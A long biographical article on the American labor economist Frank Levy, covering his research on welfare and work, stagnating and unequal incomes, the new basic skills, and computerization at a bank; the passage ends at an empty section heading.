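# Frank Levy, economist of American incomes, skills and computerized work

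## Education, posts and lines of research

Frank Levy (born 1941) is an American labor economist who studies what people in the United States earn, why their earnings have become more unequal, and how computers change their work. He spent the last part of his teaching career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the Department of Urban Studies and Planning's catalogue page lists him as Daniel Rose Professor Emeritus and Professor Emeritus of Urban Economics.

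Other economists cite Levy mostly for *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2003 paper in which he, David Autor and Richard Murnane broke jobs down into tasks and asked which tasks a computer could do by following programmed rules. In March 2026 *Details about Frank Levy*, a page on the economics research index EconPapers, showed 3,370 citations of it. A 1992 review of American earnings with Murnane was second with 677, and a 1995 paper on cognitive skills and wages, with Murnane and John Willett, had 578. The 2003 paper remains in use because economists who try to work out which jobs artificial intelligence will change still often begin by breaking jobs into tasks. Levy began studying computers and work after two decades of research on city government, welfare and family incomes.

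### The career in order

Levy earned an undergraduate degree at MIT and a doctorate at Yale, both in economics, according to Expertise Finder, a directory of academics. He received the doctorate in 1969, according to his page on RePEc, a database of economists and their papers. He then taught for ten years at the University of California, Berkeley, and for eleven at the University of Maryland at College Park, and worked for four at the Urban Institute, a policy research organization in Washington. He moved to MIT in 1992.

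Those spans come from Levy's own short biography, which Coursalytics' *Frank Levy* page reproduces. They add up to 25 years, but only 23 years passed between his doctorate and his move to MIT, so either some of the posts overlapped or he started at Berkeley before Yale awarded the degree. His publications help date the posts. A 1974 book came out of a Berkeley research project, and by 1987 he was a professor at Maryland's School of Public Affairs.

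Levy was not in an economics department at either Maryland or MIT. The other emeritus professors in his MIT department include a historian, a sociologist and a specialist in real estate finance. It is hard to say how far this shaped his research, but in the acknowledgments to *Dollars and Dreams*, his book on American incomes, Levy (1987) thanked six people who had "expanded my sense of what an economist can do". They included James Tobin, the Yale economist, and Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who founded Berkeley's Graduate School of Public Policy and was its first dean (Los Angeles Times, *Aaron Wildavsky; Dean of Political Science at UC Berkeley*).

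### City services and welfare

In 1971 Levy and Edwin Truman published an article on decentralization in a political science journal. Levy then wrote *Urban outcomes* (1974) with Meltsner and Wildavsky, a study of schools, streets and libraries in Oakland, California, sponsored by Berkeley's Oakland Project. In 1982 he and two co-authors looked for the sources of growth in California's local government employment between 1964 and 1978.

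By the end of the 1970s Levy was also working on poverty. His main paper on welfare was about Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the chief American cash aid program for poor families with children, most of them headed by single mothers. AFDC paid the most to mothers who earned nothing and reduced the payment as their earnings rose. Reformers wanted to reduce the payment more slowly, so that mothers would gain more from working.

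Letting welfare recipients keep more of their earnings can encourage some women to work more and others to work less. Suppose a program pays $300 a month to a mother with no earnings and takes away a dollar for each dollar she earns. She gains nothing from her first $300 of wages, so a small job is hardly worth taking. The payment reaches zero when she earns $300, which economists call the breakeven income. If the program instead takes away only 50 cents per dollar, a mother already on welfare keeps half of what she earns and may well work more. But the breakeven income doubles to $600, so the reform also reaches women who were never on the program. One who earns $450 used to get nothing and now qualifies for $75. Shorter hours become more attractive to her, both because she has a little more money without working for it and because giving up $100 of wages now lowers her total income by only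 $50.

In *The Labor Supply of Female Household Heads*, Levy (1979) estimated how changes to AFDC's rules affected the work of women who headed households, whether or not they received benefits. He found that any change that raised the breakeven income lowered this population's expected hours of work. Current recipients might work more, but women newly drawn onto the program cut their hours by more than enough to offset the gain. A study that followed only women already on welfare would miss those cuts and could find that work had increased. Levy described his estimating method as approximate, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

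Levy later wrote about the job prospects of Black men (1980) and, with Richard Michel of the Urban Institute, about how much good "work for welfare" would do (1986). He credited Michel with some of the ideas in *Dollars and Dreams* in the book's acknowledgments.

### MIT, Harvard and Duke

At MIT, Levy's research moved toward computers and offshoring, the practice of sending work to another country. MIT ILP's *Prof. Frank Levy*, a profile by the university's industry relations office, lists these two topics first, then income inequality, living standards and the economics of education. Levy did much of this work with Murnane, an economist of education at Harvard.

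After retiring from teaching, Levy held two research posts. Harvard Medical School's *Frank Levy* page lists him as a senior research associate in the Department of Health Care Policy, working on a history of the economics and technology of medical imaging. By 2023 he was a faculty affiliate in the strategy group of Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. There he and Scott Abrahams were studying the decline of manufacturing jobs since 1979, and its political effects, across the 722 commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) that cover the continental United States.

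Levy's interest in medical imaging began with offshoring. In the mid-2000s journalists often cited radiology as proof that globalization threatened doctors as much as call-center staff, since a hospital could send a scan overnight to India, where radiologists earned about an eighth as much as American radiologists. Levy and Yu (2006) examined this claim in *Offshoring Radiology Services to India*. Kyoung-Hee Yu, then a doctoral student at MIT, did three weeks of field research in India, while Levy interviewed American radiologists and watched them work. They found that about fifteen Indian radiologists were reading American scans.

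Regulation explained much of this. To read American scans legally, a radiologist had to complete an American hospital residency, pass the American board examinations, and hold a license from the patient's state at the time of the scan and privileges at the hospital. Without these, nobody would sell the radiologist malpractice insurance. One Indian firm tried to get around the rule by offering Indian-trained doctors as "virtual residents", whose overnight readings an American would check in the morning. It could not get insurance and gave up after several months. India also had no radiologists to spare, with about 5,500 for 1.08 billion people, compared with 27,000 for 298 million in the United States. Levy and Yu thought that software able to read the simpler images would eventually disrupt the profession more than Indian radiologists could, although American regulators had then approved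 only two such programs, both as second opinions. Levy and Yu also studied Britain and Singapore, which were more open than the United States to readings by Indian radiologists. In the version published later, *Offshoring Professional Services* (2010), Yu and Levy compared the same three countries and criticized existing theories of which jobs can move abroad for overlooking national institutions and the rules of professions.

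Levy later wrote about pay. *How Radiologists Are Paid* (Levy and Rosen, 2020) is a four-part economic history that also includes a good deal of politics. It opens with the creation in the 1960s of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, which gave radiologists the right to bill independently. The second part covers the CT scanner, which arrived in the early 1970s. Medicare pays one fee for reading a scan and another, the technical fee, for the use of the machine. The technical fee stayed generous for decades, which gave owners a reason to buy more machines and keep them busy. Levy and Yu put the owner's share of the payment for a CT or MRI scan at 80 to 85 percent.

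### Five economic terms

Most of Levy's arguments about wages and computers rely on a few terms from labor economics. Real income is income adjusted for changes in prices, so that different years can be compared. If a family's income rises 10 percent, from $50,000 to $55,000, and prices also rise 10 percent, the family can buy only what it could before, so its real income has not changed. Economists make the adjustment by stating every year's income in the dollars of a single year, which is why Levy's 1987 publications give many amounts "in 1984 dollars".

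Labor productivity is output per hour of work. If a bakery's staff bake 400 loaves in 40 hours of work, their productivity is 10 loaves an hour. A better oven might raise that to 12, a gain of 20 percent. The bakers may not benefit, since the owner may keep the gain or customers may get cheaper bread. Over long periods, however, an economy can hardly keep raising hourly pay unless workers also produce more per hour. Levy (1987), in *Changes in the Distribution of American Family Incomes, 1947 to 1984*, called rising productivity "the ultimate source of rising wages". Levy's 1989 chapter, *Recent Trends in US Earnings and Family Incomes*, gives figures for 1960 to 1973, when productivity and pay rose together. Productivity in American business outside farming grew by 2.4 percent a year, or about 36 percent in total, while the median real income of men who worked full time all year rose by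 40 percent, from $19,638 to $27,490 in 1987 dollars.

The college earnings premium is how much more workers with a bachelor's degree earn than workers with only a high school diploma. If the first group averages $60,000 and the second $40,000, the premium is 50 percent. It can rise even if no graduate gets a raise, since a fall in the high school group's average to $37,500 would bring it to 60 percent. According to Levy's biography, as reproduced by Coursalytics, the American premium reached its low point in 1979, when the number of manufacturing jobs peaked. The premium rose considerably over the following 40 years.

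A machine can lower workers' pay by doing their task, which makes it a substitute, or raise their pay by making their remaining work more valuable, which makes it a complement. Levy and Yu took their example of substitution from banking. In the 1980s a mortgage underwriter read each application and judged how likely the borrower was to default, and by 2006 a computer did this with an equation. Their example of a complement came from radiology. Better scanners led doctors to order more scans, and imaging procedures under Medicare alone rose from 106 million in 1997 to 150 million in 2003. Software could not yet interpret most of the images, so hospitals needed more of radiologists' time, and radiologists' pay reflected this demand. The same occupation can move from one case to the other, since a program that read scans reliably would substitute for at least part of a radiologist's job.

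Skill-biased technical change is technological change that raises employers' demand for educated workers relative to others. For example, a company with 30 college graduates and 70 high school graduates might install computers and then prefer 40 and 60 at the same rates of pay. If most companies want the same change and the supply of college graduates has not grown, they bid against one another for graduates, and the college earnings premium rises, say from 40 to 55 percent. A rising premium alone does not show that this has happened, because the premium would also rise if colleges turned out fewer graduates. The evidence is much stronger when the premium rises even as graduates become more plentiful, since demand for them must then have grown faster than supply. Even then, the increase in demand could have come from computers, trade or something else that happened in the same years.

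## Why American incomes stalled and spread apart

Slow growth and rising inequality can occur separately, and in *Dollars and Dreams* Levy argued that slow growth had hurt the American middle class more. By the mid-1980s, newspapers and magazines were reporting that the middle class was vanishing, and many of the writers blamed growing inequality.

He compared the distribution of family income to a circus tent. The tent's shape stands for how families divide the total, and the height of the ground under it stands for average income. From 1947 to 1973 the country kept moving the tent to higher ground, and over the next twelve years it slid back a little. The shape hardly changed, though the acts and the audience inside did. The Census Bureau figures that Levy used, with incomes in 1984 dollars, look like this:

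| | 1947 | 1973 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median family income | $14,100 | $28,200 | $26,433 |
| Share of all family income going to the poorest fifth | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Share going to the richest fifth | 43.0% | 41.1% | 42.9% |

The small changes in shares still mattered to poor families. If the poorest fifth had kept the 5.6 percent share it received in 1969, its average family would have had $8,695 in 1984 instead of $7,297. But the richest fifth had also received more than eight times as much as the poorest in 1947, when few people thought the middle class was disappearing. Levy thought this was because most families in 1947 could expect to be better off in a few years, whatever their place in the distribution.

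### The quiet depression

Until 1973 the real weekly earnings of 40-year-old men grew by 2.5 to 3 percent a year. After that, wages stagnated and in many cases fell. Levy called this a "quiet depression". Economists normally identify a depression by unemployment, but he thought living standards were a better long-run measure. The average family's real income rose by 30 percent under President Eisenhower despite two recessions, and it fell by 7 percent between 1973 and 1980. The depression was quiet because its main symptom was slow productivity growth, which was reported on the twelfth page of the *New York Times* business section, while unemployment figures appeared regularly on the evening news.

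Levy's best illustration follows a man from age 40 to age 50. Most men have had their big promotions by 40, so in any single year 40-year-olds and 50-year-olds have similar incomes. If a man's income rises a lot between those ages, it is mainly because pay is rising throughout the economy. The income of a typical man who was 40 in 1949 rose 34 percent by the time he was 50, from $12,858 to $17,290. Men who were 40 in 1959 gained 29 percent. A man who was 40 in 1973 started much higher, at $28,118, but by 1984 his income had fallen 14 percent, to $24,132. Getting older accounts for little of that loss, because in 1973 the incomes of men of about 50 were only 3 percent lower than those of men of about 40.

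The size of the loss depends on how one measures prices. Levy used the Consumer Price Index, which then gave a lot of weight to the rising cost of buying a house, though many men of 50 had bought theirs years before. He noted that with a broader index of consumer spending, the loss was 6 percent. The figures also leave out employers' payments for health insurance, which were growing fast. Two years later, in *Recent Trends in U.S. Earnings and Family Incomes*, Levy (1989) used the broader index and looked only at men who worked full time all year. He compared men of about 50 in 1973 with men of the same age in 1986 and found that their median income had grown by 5.9 percent per decade, down from 20 to 30 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. So it is safer to say that men's pay almost stopped growing than that it fell.

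Family incomes held up better than wages because more family members went to work. In the late 1940s one wife in five had a job, and by the mid-1980s more than half did. Families also had fewer children and borrowed more, which helps explain why consumer spending per person had grown by 1.8 percent a year since 1970, faster than in the 1950s, a fact that puzzled readers of the gloomy newspaper stories.

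Levy thought the official statistics missed some of the harm this did. A couple in their fifties with one earner and an old fixed-rate mortgage could have the same income as a couple of 30 with two earners, a new mortgage and no children yet, and the Census Bureau would record them as equals. Levy called the difference between them an inequality of prospects, meaning an unequal chance of ever reaching a middle-class life. People who already had a house and job seniority were fairly well protected after 1973, as were retired people, whose Social Security benefits rose with prices, but the young had to pay the new prices out of stagnant wages. Before 1973, a man of 30 typically earned about 15 percent more than his father had earned when the son left home. By 30, a man who had left home in 1973 was earning 25 percent less than his father had.

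Levy acknowledged that he could only partly explain the slowdown. The big oil price increases of 1973–74 and 1979–80 each cut purchasing power by about 5 percent. Productivity growth fell from an average of at least 2.5 percent a year to 0.8 percent between 1973 and 1982, for reasons that included inflation, energy costs and an influx of inexperienced workers. Levy cited estimates by the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison that labor force growth accounted for only about 0.2 points of a 1.5-point slowdown, even though American employment grew by 29 percent between 1973 and 1986 and each extra worker might have added less to output. Productivity had also slowed in countries whose labor forces were not growing quickly.

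In 1987 Levy expected the stagnation to prove a bad episode, like the Great Depression, and thought growth could return to normal if the country dealt with its foreign borrowing and dependence on imports.

### Were the good jobs disappearing?

In *The Deindustrialization of America* (1982), the economists Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison instead blamed the loss of middle-income factory jobs. Other writers added that service work ranged from fast food to investment banking with little in between, so a service economy would have a smaller middle class.

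Levy doubted this partly because the shift to services was so old. Services already accounted for more than half of all hours worked in 1947, and nobody had worried while wages were rising. He also found that among men who worked full time, earnings were almost as unequal in mining, construction and manufacturing as in services. In 1969 a full-time service worker at the 75th percentile of earnings made 2.00 times as much as one at the 25th, and the ratio in the goods industries was 1.95. When part-timers were included, the ratios were 3.29 and 2.25, but most of that difference came from part-timers in shops, many of them young men who wanted part-time work. Between 1979 and 1984, inequality among full-time workers rose inside both sectors, which could not have been caused by men moving from one sector to the other.

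Levy considered the loss of factory jobs harmful. About 5.1 million established workers lost their jobs to plant closings and cutbacks between 1979 and early 1984, half of them in manufacturing. A follow-up survey found 40 percent of all these displaced workers without work. Levy blamed the deep recession of 1980–82 and then federal budget deficits, which kept interest rates high and drew in foreign money. The dollar became so expensive that even efficient American manufacturers had trouble exporting.

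Bluestone and Harrison returned to the subject in *The Great American Job Machine*, a paper for Congress's Joint Economic Committee. They calculated that 58 percent of the net new jobs created between 1979 and 1984 paid less than $7,012 a year. In his 1989 chapter Levy objected that a low annual figure need not mean a bad job. The worker might be a teenager, or might have chosen to work three months of the year at a good hourly wage. He therefore compared people of the same sex, age and education who worked full time all year. These are the mean earnings of those aged 25 to 34, in 1987 dollars:

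| | 1973 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high school diploma | $26,364 | $22,226 | −16% |
| Men, four years of college | $32,036 | $31,745 | −1% |
| Women, high school diploma | $15,157 | $15,700 | +4% |
| Women, four years of college | $20,733 | $23,333 | +13% |

Women still earned much less than men, and some of their gain came from longer hours. Young men who had not gone to college lost the most. In 1973, 27 percent of those with only a high school diploma earned $20,000 or less from a full-time job, and by 1986, 47.5 percent did.

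Levy found that the supply of workers could not explain the pattern. Counting part-time workers, the number of men aged 25 to 34 with four years of college rose by 83 percent, and their earnings rose by 3 percent. The number of high school graduates of the same age rose by only 58 percent, yet their earnings fell by 20 percent. Employers must have been shifting their demand toward educated workers. This was a surprise because in 1976 the economist Richard Freeman had published *The Overeducated American*, on the falling value of a degree. The median income of young male college graduates was 15 percent above that of high school graduates in 1973 and 50 percent above it in 1986.

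Evidence in the same chapter partly supports Bluestone and Harrison. In 1973, young men with a high school diploma earned about 13 percent less in retail than in nondurable manufacturing (food, textiles, chemicals and so on). By 1986 they earned about 32 percent less, though shorter hours may account for some of the gap. But young high school graduates in nondurable manufacturing also earned 13 percent less in 1986 than their predecessors had in 1973, and the number of factory jobs lost cannot explain that drop.

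### From a bad episode to a lasting division

By the late 1990s the economy had recovered and unemployment was low, yet wages were still growing slowly and inequality was high. This counted against the idea that most of the trouble came from a temporary episode. In *The New Dollars and Dreams*, a revised and expanded edition of the earlier book, Levy gave much more attention to how employers had reorganized work. He still rejected the view that the growth of services was the main cause, and now thought a more fundamental cause was that jobs in every part of the economy required more education and skill. He also covered deregulation, corporate downsizing, immigration and the computerization of work, and examined whether "winner-take-all" markets explained the concentration of very high incomes.

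Rising demand for skill helps explain why graduates pulled ahead, but not why earlier technological change, such as the mechanization of farming, coincided with broadly shared gains. Levy took up that problem with Peter Temin, an economic historian at MIT. In *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, Levy and Temin (2007) argued that institutions shaped the distribution of income both before and after 1980. In the early postwar decades these included strong unions, a high minimum wage and progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes. Another was the 1950 contract between General Motors and the autoworkers' union, known as the Treaty of Detroit, which promised regular raises and protection against inflation and set a pattern for bargaining elsewhere. The government supported all of these because it wanted workers in general to share in growth. After 1980 the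 country reversed course on each. Levy and Temin accepted that trade and skill-biased technical change affected pay, but thought the effect depended on institutions.

To measure the change, they constructed a "bargaining power index", which a Miami economics blog explained in *Institutions and Inequality* (2007) as the median worker's annual compensation divided by the value of average annual output per worker. If the median worker receives $40,000 and output per worker is $80,000, the index is 0.5. If output per worker then rises to $120,000 and the median worker's compensation to $48,000, the index falls to 0.4, even though the worker is better off. The actual index began to fall in the 1970s and fell faster in the 1980s.

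This was a considerable change of emphasis from 1989, when Levy concluded that slow growth in output per worker explained nearly all of the slowdown in earnings. He acknowledged then that employees' share of national output was slipping, but estimated that restoring it to its 1980 level would have raised pay in 1986 by only about 4 percent. The 2007 index was meant to show who got the growth that did take place.

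Economists who see skill as the main cause reasonably reply that the index's name assumes why it moves. If computers made engineers and managers much more productive but did little for workers in the middle, average output would rise faster than median pay and the index would fall, even if no one's bargaining power changed. Levy's own figures from the 1980s, which show graduates' relative earnings rising even as graduates became more plentiful, are part of the evidence for this view. But the college earnings premium doesn't settle the question either, because unions and minimum wages helped workers without degrees most, so weakening these institutions would also have widened the gap.

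Autor (2019) restated the technological case with an emphasis on occupations. He argued that workers without college degrees had moved from specialized middle-skill jobs into low-wage jobs that need only generic skills, and that many of the changes responsible were technological in origin. The share of these workers in middle-paying occupations fell from 43 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 2015, and about two-thirds of that change was a shift into lower-paying work. People without degrees therefore did come to face something like the hollowed-out job market described in the magazine articles of the 1980s. Institutions could still have played a role, since a low-skill job pays more where the minimum wage is high.

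### The political map after 1979

Levy's most recent work on incomes, a study with Scott Abrahams, follows the 722 commuting zones over four decades from 1979, as factory jobs declined and the college premium rose. Coursalytics lists their May 2023 paper as *Run-Up to Populism*. According to MIT News, a version that Thomas Edsall discussed in the *New York Times* was titled *The Revival of U.S. Populism*, with a subtitle about manufacturing losses and educational gains. Edsall took the paper as an argument that today's polarization began more than forty years ago.

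A zone with many graduates and few factories could prosper from both trends of 1979, while an industrial zone with few graduates could lose from both. As a result, income became somewhat more concentrated. The 81 largest zones held 70 percent of American personal income in 1980, but by 2019 only 70 zones held that share, according to a summary of the study in Public Seminar (2024). Abrahams and Levy also compared the presidential elections of 1980 and 2016 and found that only 157 of the 722 zones switched parties. Zones on the coasts moved to the Democrats, and a cluster in the Midwest moved to the Republicans.

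The comparison is limited because it counts a thinly populated zone the same as Los Angeles and depends on its two endpoint years, one of which, 1980, was a Republican landslide. A map also cannot show that lost factories changed anyone's vote, although pay figures for the region make the idea plausible. According to work by Teresa Ghilarducci and Siavash Radpour cited in Public Seminar, older workers in Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin made $3,600 more than their counterparts elsewhere in 1979 and $4,000 less in 2015.

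Figures for an area can also hide what happened to the people who were there at the start. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025) describes areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. These areas changed quickly after 2010, but the people entering their job markets were disproportionately young, female and college-educated, and typically took low-wage work outside manufacturing. The workers originally hit by the imports saw no comparable recovery. In 1987 Levy had expected a growing economy to let displaced workers regain their old standard of living within a few years, but these workers did not regain theirs.

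Whether such losses turned voters toward Donald Trump is a separate dispute, and Levy has contributed evidence against a purely economic explanation. In an earlier paper on the white working-class vote, Turney, O'Brian, Levy and colleagues concluded that cultural resentment was probably a stronger motive than economics in 2016. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* also argues that economics is only part of the explanation, though it accepts that regions hit hard by Chinese imports gave Trump more support. The two papers Levy co-wrote are compatible, because one traces how regions changed over nearly four decades and the other examines what moved individual voters in a single election.

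## Work with Richard Murnane on skills, and the turn to computers

By 1989 Levy had concluded that employers wanted more educated workers than before, but he could not learn from earnings statistics what those workers could do that others could not. He took up the question with Murnane. Most of Murnane's research focused on the relationship between education and the economy, according to Harvard Gazette's *The computer ate my job* (2004). Both men wanted to know why the pay of less educated workers had fallen.

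Levy and Murnane started with *U.S. Earnings Levels and Earnings Inequality* (1992), a review of recent trends in American pay and the explanations economists had proposed. Research of this kind usually sorts workers by years of schooling. But two people with the same diploma can know very different amounts, so Levy and Murnane next looked for data on what people had learned.

### Mathematics scores and later pay

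They found the data in two national surveys, one of students who finished high school in 1972 and one of students who finished in 1980. Both groups took the same test of basic mathematics in their senior year, and the surveys recorded their wages six years later, at about age 24. John Willett, a colleague of Murnane's at Harvard, joined them for the analysis. In *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (1995), Murnane, Willett and Levy found that basic skills made a bigger difference to pay in 1986 than in 1978.

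A press release, Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (1995), gives the figures for people who went straight from high school to work. This table shows how much more those who had mastered fractions, decimals and line graphs earned at 24 than those who understood them poorly, in 1988 dollars:

| | Class of 1972 | Class of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
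| Men | $0.48 an hour | $1.14 an hour |
| Women | $0.78 an hour | $1.48 an hour |

For a man who worked full time all year, the difference grew from $960 to $2,280. Reading scores gave similar but slightly weaker results.

The study also bears on the college earnings premium, because students who go on to college tend to have better scores already. Suppose that college graduates had scored 10 points higher in high school, and that each point was worth 5 cents an hour in 1978 and 12 cents in 1986. Their lead would have grown from 50 cents an hour to $1.20 even if college had taught them nothing more useful than before. Murnane and colleagues therefore compared people with the same high school scores. The whole increase in the premium disappeared among women and half of it among men, according to *A Civil Society Demands Education for Good Jobs*, a 1997 article by Murnane and Levy for ASCD,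 an association of educators.

Scores may partly reflect other things, such as persistence or help from parents, so teaching everyone more mathematics might not raise pay by these amounts. Men's scores did not yet predict their pay at age 20, perhaps because employers do not see test results and need time to find out who is good at the work. Levy thought the delay created an incentive problem, since schools had to persuade teenagers to learn mathematics that might not raise their pay in their first job.

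### The new basic skills

Murnane and Levy wrote their next book for the general public. Murnane told *Education Week* that a book for other economists would not have influenced the policy debate (Olson, 1997, *Book Sparks Debate Over Necessary Job Skills*).

Murnane and Levy, in *Teaching the New Basic Skills* (1996), began with the way successful high-wage companies hired people. They described the process at Northwestern Mutual Life, an insurance company, and at Honda of America, and also studied Diamond-Star Motors, a joint venture between Chrysler and Mitsubishi. High-wage employers were screening applicants much more carefully than they had 20 years earlier. From what these companies looked for, Murnane and Levy drew up a list of the minimum skills needed to get a middle-class job, which they called the new basic skills:

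- reading at the ninth-grade level or higher (ninth graders are about 14)
- doing mathematics at the ninth-grade level or higher
- solving problems in which one has to form and test hypotheses
- working in groups with people of different backgrounds
- communicating effectively, both orally and in writing
- using a personal computer for simple tasks such as word processing

Murnane and Levy wrote that all good employers wanted at least this much, and many wanted more. The mathematics is basic. One test question asked students to compare the price of an apple at three for 50 cents with the price at $2 a dozen (they are the same). Almost half of students finished high school without mastering problems at this level. Murnane and Levy did not think schools had got worse, since mathematics scores were slightly higher than 15 years before, but employers' requirements had risen faster.

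This suggested that employers might prefer college graduates for a reason that had little to do with what colleges teach. A high school diploma did not guarantee that its holder had the basic skills, so a company that needed only those skills might still insist on a college degree. Murnane and Levy called college "a very expensive employment agency". They expected the college earnings premium to be much smaller if every student left high school with the skills and could prove it to employers.

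They also used skills to explain why the mechanization of farming had turned out better for most workers than recent technology. Someone who lost a farm job could move to a car assembly line, where the work was hard and dirty but required no new skills. Many people who lost jobs in the 1980s and 1990s could not do the work in growing industries. In a later paper, Levy and Temin gave institutions much more of the credit.

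James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought the list went beyond the evidence. He told Olson that demand had clearly shifted toward skilled workers, but that the data were too thin to show which skills employers rewarded. His criticism is fair for most of the list. The study with Willett covered mathematics and reading, while the other four skills came from case studies of companies that Murnane and Levy had picked for their success. Later evidence supports at least the emphasis on working with others. Deming (2015), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that jobs requiring a lot of social skill had grown faster than others since 1980, and that employment and wages grew most in jobs that also required strong cognitive skills.

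A more basic disagreement was over whether skills explained inequality at all. An article in The American Prospect during the Clinton administration found little direct evidence that workers' skills had risen much faster in the 1980s than in earlier decades, or that changes in the skill mix explained much of the growth in inequality.

Other critics objected to planning schools around employers' needs. Jeremy Rifkin, who wrote *The End of Work* (1995), expected automation to eliminate most jobs and wanted schools to prepare children for voluntary and community work instead. Murnane and Levy replied that nobody could be sure about the future, so schools should consider the consequences of being wrong. They argued that teaching the basic skills would leave students slightly less prepared for community work if Rifkin was right, while largely ignoring those skills would leave a generation unable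 to get good jobs if he was wrong. They added that community groups also need people who can communicate and work with others.

In *The New Division of Labor*, Bautz (2004) asked Murnane and Levy about citizenship. They accepted that schools should do more than prepare students to earn a living, but argued that a stable democracy depends on most people sharing in the country's economic gains. Their reply is strongest against schools that neglect mathematics and reading altogether, and weaker against a school that teaches both and also gives a lot of time to civic life.

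### From skills to computers

Computers were a small part of the new basic skills, but many economists had come to believe computers were the reason employers wanted educated workers. Several studies had found that industries and plants with more computers also employed more educated people. Economists who explained this as skill-biased technical change were naming a correlation without saying how computers caused it. The term also suggested a single scale of skill, with computers replacing the people at the bottom. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) pointed out in *Upstairs, Downstairs* that this did not fit what computers could do. Computers could handle bookkeeping and filing, but programmers had made little progress in automating floor mopping, which requires much less schooling.

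In *With What Skills Are Computers a Complement?*, Levy and Murnane (1996) asked which skills are responsible if computers make some workers more valuable. They looked for answers inside individual firms.

MIT News' *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write* described *The New Division of Labor*, Levy's 2004 book with Murnane, as an outgrowth of their work with David Autor. But the 1996 paper appeared two years before the three began their fieldwork together. Judging by the order of the papers, Levy and Murnane probably first asked what skills employers wanted, then what had changed in the work. For a project at the Russell Sage Foundation, they planned case studies of car sales and repair, stockbroking, health care and banking. They set out to identify which kinds of work computers could take over, rather than assume that computers would replace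 the less educated.

In *Computerization and Skills* (1999), Beamish, Levy and Murnane studied a group of New England car dealerships that they called Sam Adams Motors. They began by noting that the unemployment rate was 4.3 percent, despite the old prediction that computers would cause mass unemployment. Computers had not made the repair shop's mechanics unnecessary, because diagnostic software can check only for problems that its programmers expected. In a 2004 lecture, Murnane described a car that a mechanic could not start, even though the computer showed all its systems running perfectly. The mechanic had to work out what was wrong without the software's help.

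Levy was a thesis adviser to Anne Beamish, a doctoral student in his department. In *Creating Communities of Practice*, Beamish (2000) used the same dealerships to examine why Ford's dealers were unenthusiastic about Fordstar, a satellite network that broadcast training to 6,000 dealerships. She concluded that the employees were reacting reasonably to their working conditions. Mechanics, parts staff, service advisers and salespeople responded differently to the technology because their conditions differed.

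Autor had worked as a programmer before he went to graduate school at Harvard, where Murnane was one of his professors, according to Wellisz (2017), in *Late Bloomer*. At the time, researchers studying computers' effect on pay usually compared people who used a computer at work with people who did not. In Clement (2016), *Interview with David Autor*, Autor said he thought this approach was wrong because a computer can change the job of someone who never touches one, and because the ability to use a computer may matter less than the work that computers leave for people. His own assistant used to spend much of her time typing and filing. After computers took over most of that, she organized, coordinated and dealt with problems, which was more demanding than using the computer.

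### Two floors of Cabot Bank

"Cabot Bank" is a made-up name for one of the 20 largest banks in the United States. In April 1998 Autor, Levy and Murnane interviewed the vice president in charge of two departments there, along with his two senior managers. Over the next 15 months they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, and watched each department at work for about ten hours. The bank also gave them its figures on pay and productivity.

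Both departments processed checks. The one downstairs handled the 2.8 million checks that customers deposited each day and sent about 3 percent of them upstairs as "exceptions", for example because the account did not have enough money or the customer had asked the bank to stop payment. Both departments had always worked with paper, and a paper check can be in only one place at a time. In 1994 the bank began introducing software that read the amounts and cameras that photographed every check, so that clerks could call up the images on their computers.

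Until then, each worker downstairs had done a whole series of tasks. A proof machine operator would take a bundle of several hundred checks from a store, remove the staples, type in the amount of each check and compare the total with the store's deposit slip. If the two did not match, she looked for the mistake. By 1999 the software could read the amounts on about 57 percent of checks, and the bank had divided the remaining work into three narrower jobs. Autor and colleagues give these figures, with pay in 1998 dollars:

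| Job | Workers per million checks | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| **1988** | | |
| Proof machine operator | 67 | $10.03 |
| **1998** | | |
| Check preparer (removes staples, turns checks the same way) | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer (types in amounts the software cannot read) | 15 | $10 plus a bonus |
| Image balancer (finds errors in deposits) | 22 | $11.00 |

The bank therefore needed 53 workers for every million checks instead of 67. It laid nobody off, because the number of checks had almost tripled since 1988.

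Autor and colleagues suspected that the old job had combined so many tasks because passing paper between people took time. Once images could move between computers almost for free, the bank no longer had to pay someone who was good at finding errors to remove staples. Most proof machine operators managed the move to image balancing after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The best keyers earned more, at $13.50 an hour, but their jobs looked less secure because the software was improving and people could key from images anywhere. Another bank, SunTrust, was already sending images from many cities to a site near Atlanta. Levy later studied whether work in radiology could move in the same way.

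Upstairs, the jobs were narrow to begin with. One group of clerks checked signatures, another processed stop-payment orders and another dealt with overdrafts. A customer who was short of cash might write several checks and then try to stop them. Three clerks could search boxes for the same check, each knowing only part of what had happened, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees. One manager said that people "checked their brains at the door", and staff turnover was 30 percent a year.

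The vice president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers asked the clerks what irritated them, and the clerks said the bank should divide the work by customer account, so that one person handled every problem with an account. After 80 hours of training, clerks began working this way before the cameras upstairs were in use. The number of clerks needed to handle 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530, which surprised the managers. A year after imaging arrived, it was down to 470. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost positions, but the bank again avoided layoffs because so many people left anyway.

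Average pay rose 27 percent after inflation, from $10.64 an hour to $13.50, partly because other banks would have wanted clerks with this training. The comparison may not be exact, because the journal article gives $10.64 as the 1993 average for the 80 percent of staff in lower-level jobs and $13.50 as the 1998 average for the whole department. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter version by the same authors for the Boston Fed, dates the lower figure to 1988 and says both averages cover lower-level workers. If the 1998 figure also includes higher-level staff, whose share had grown from 20 to 35 percent, it overstates the typical clerk's raise.

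### Managers' choices and the limits of one bank

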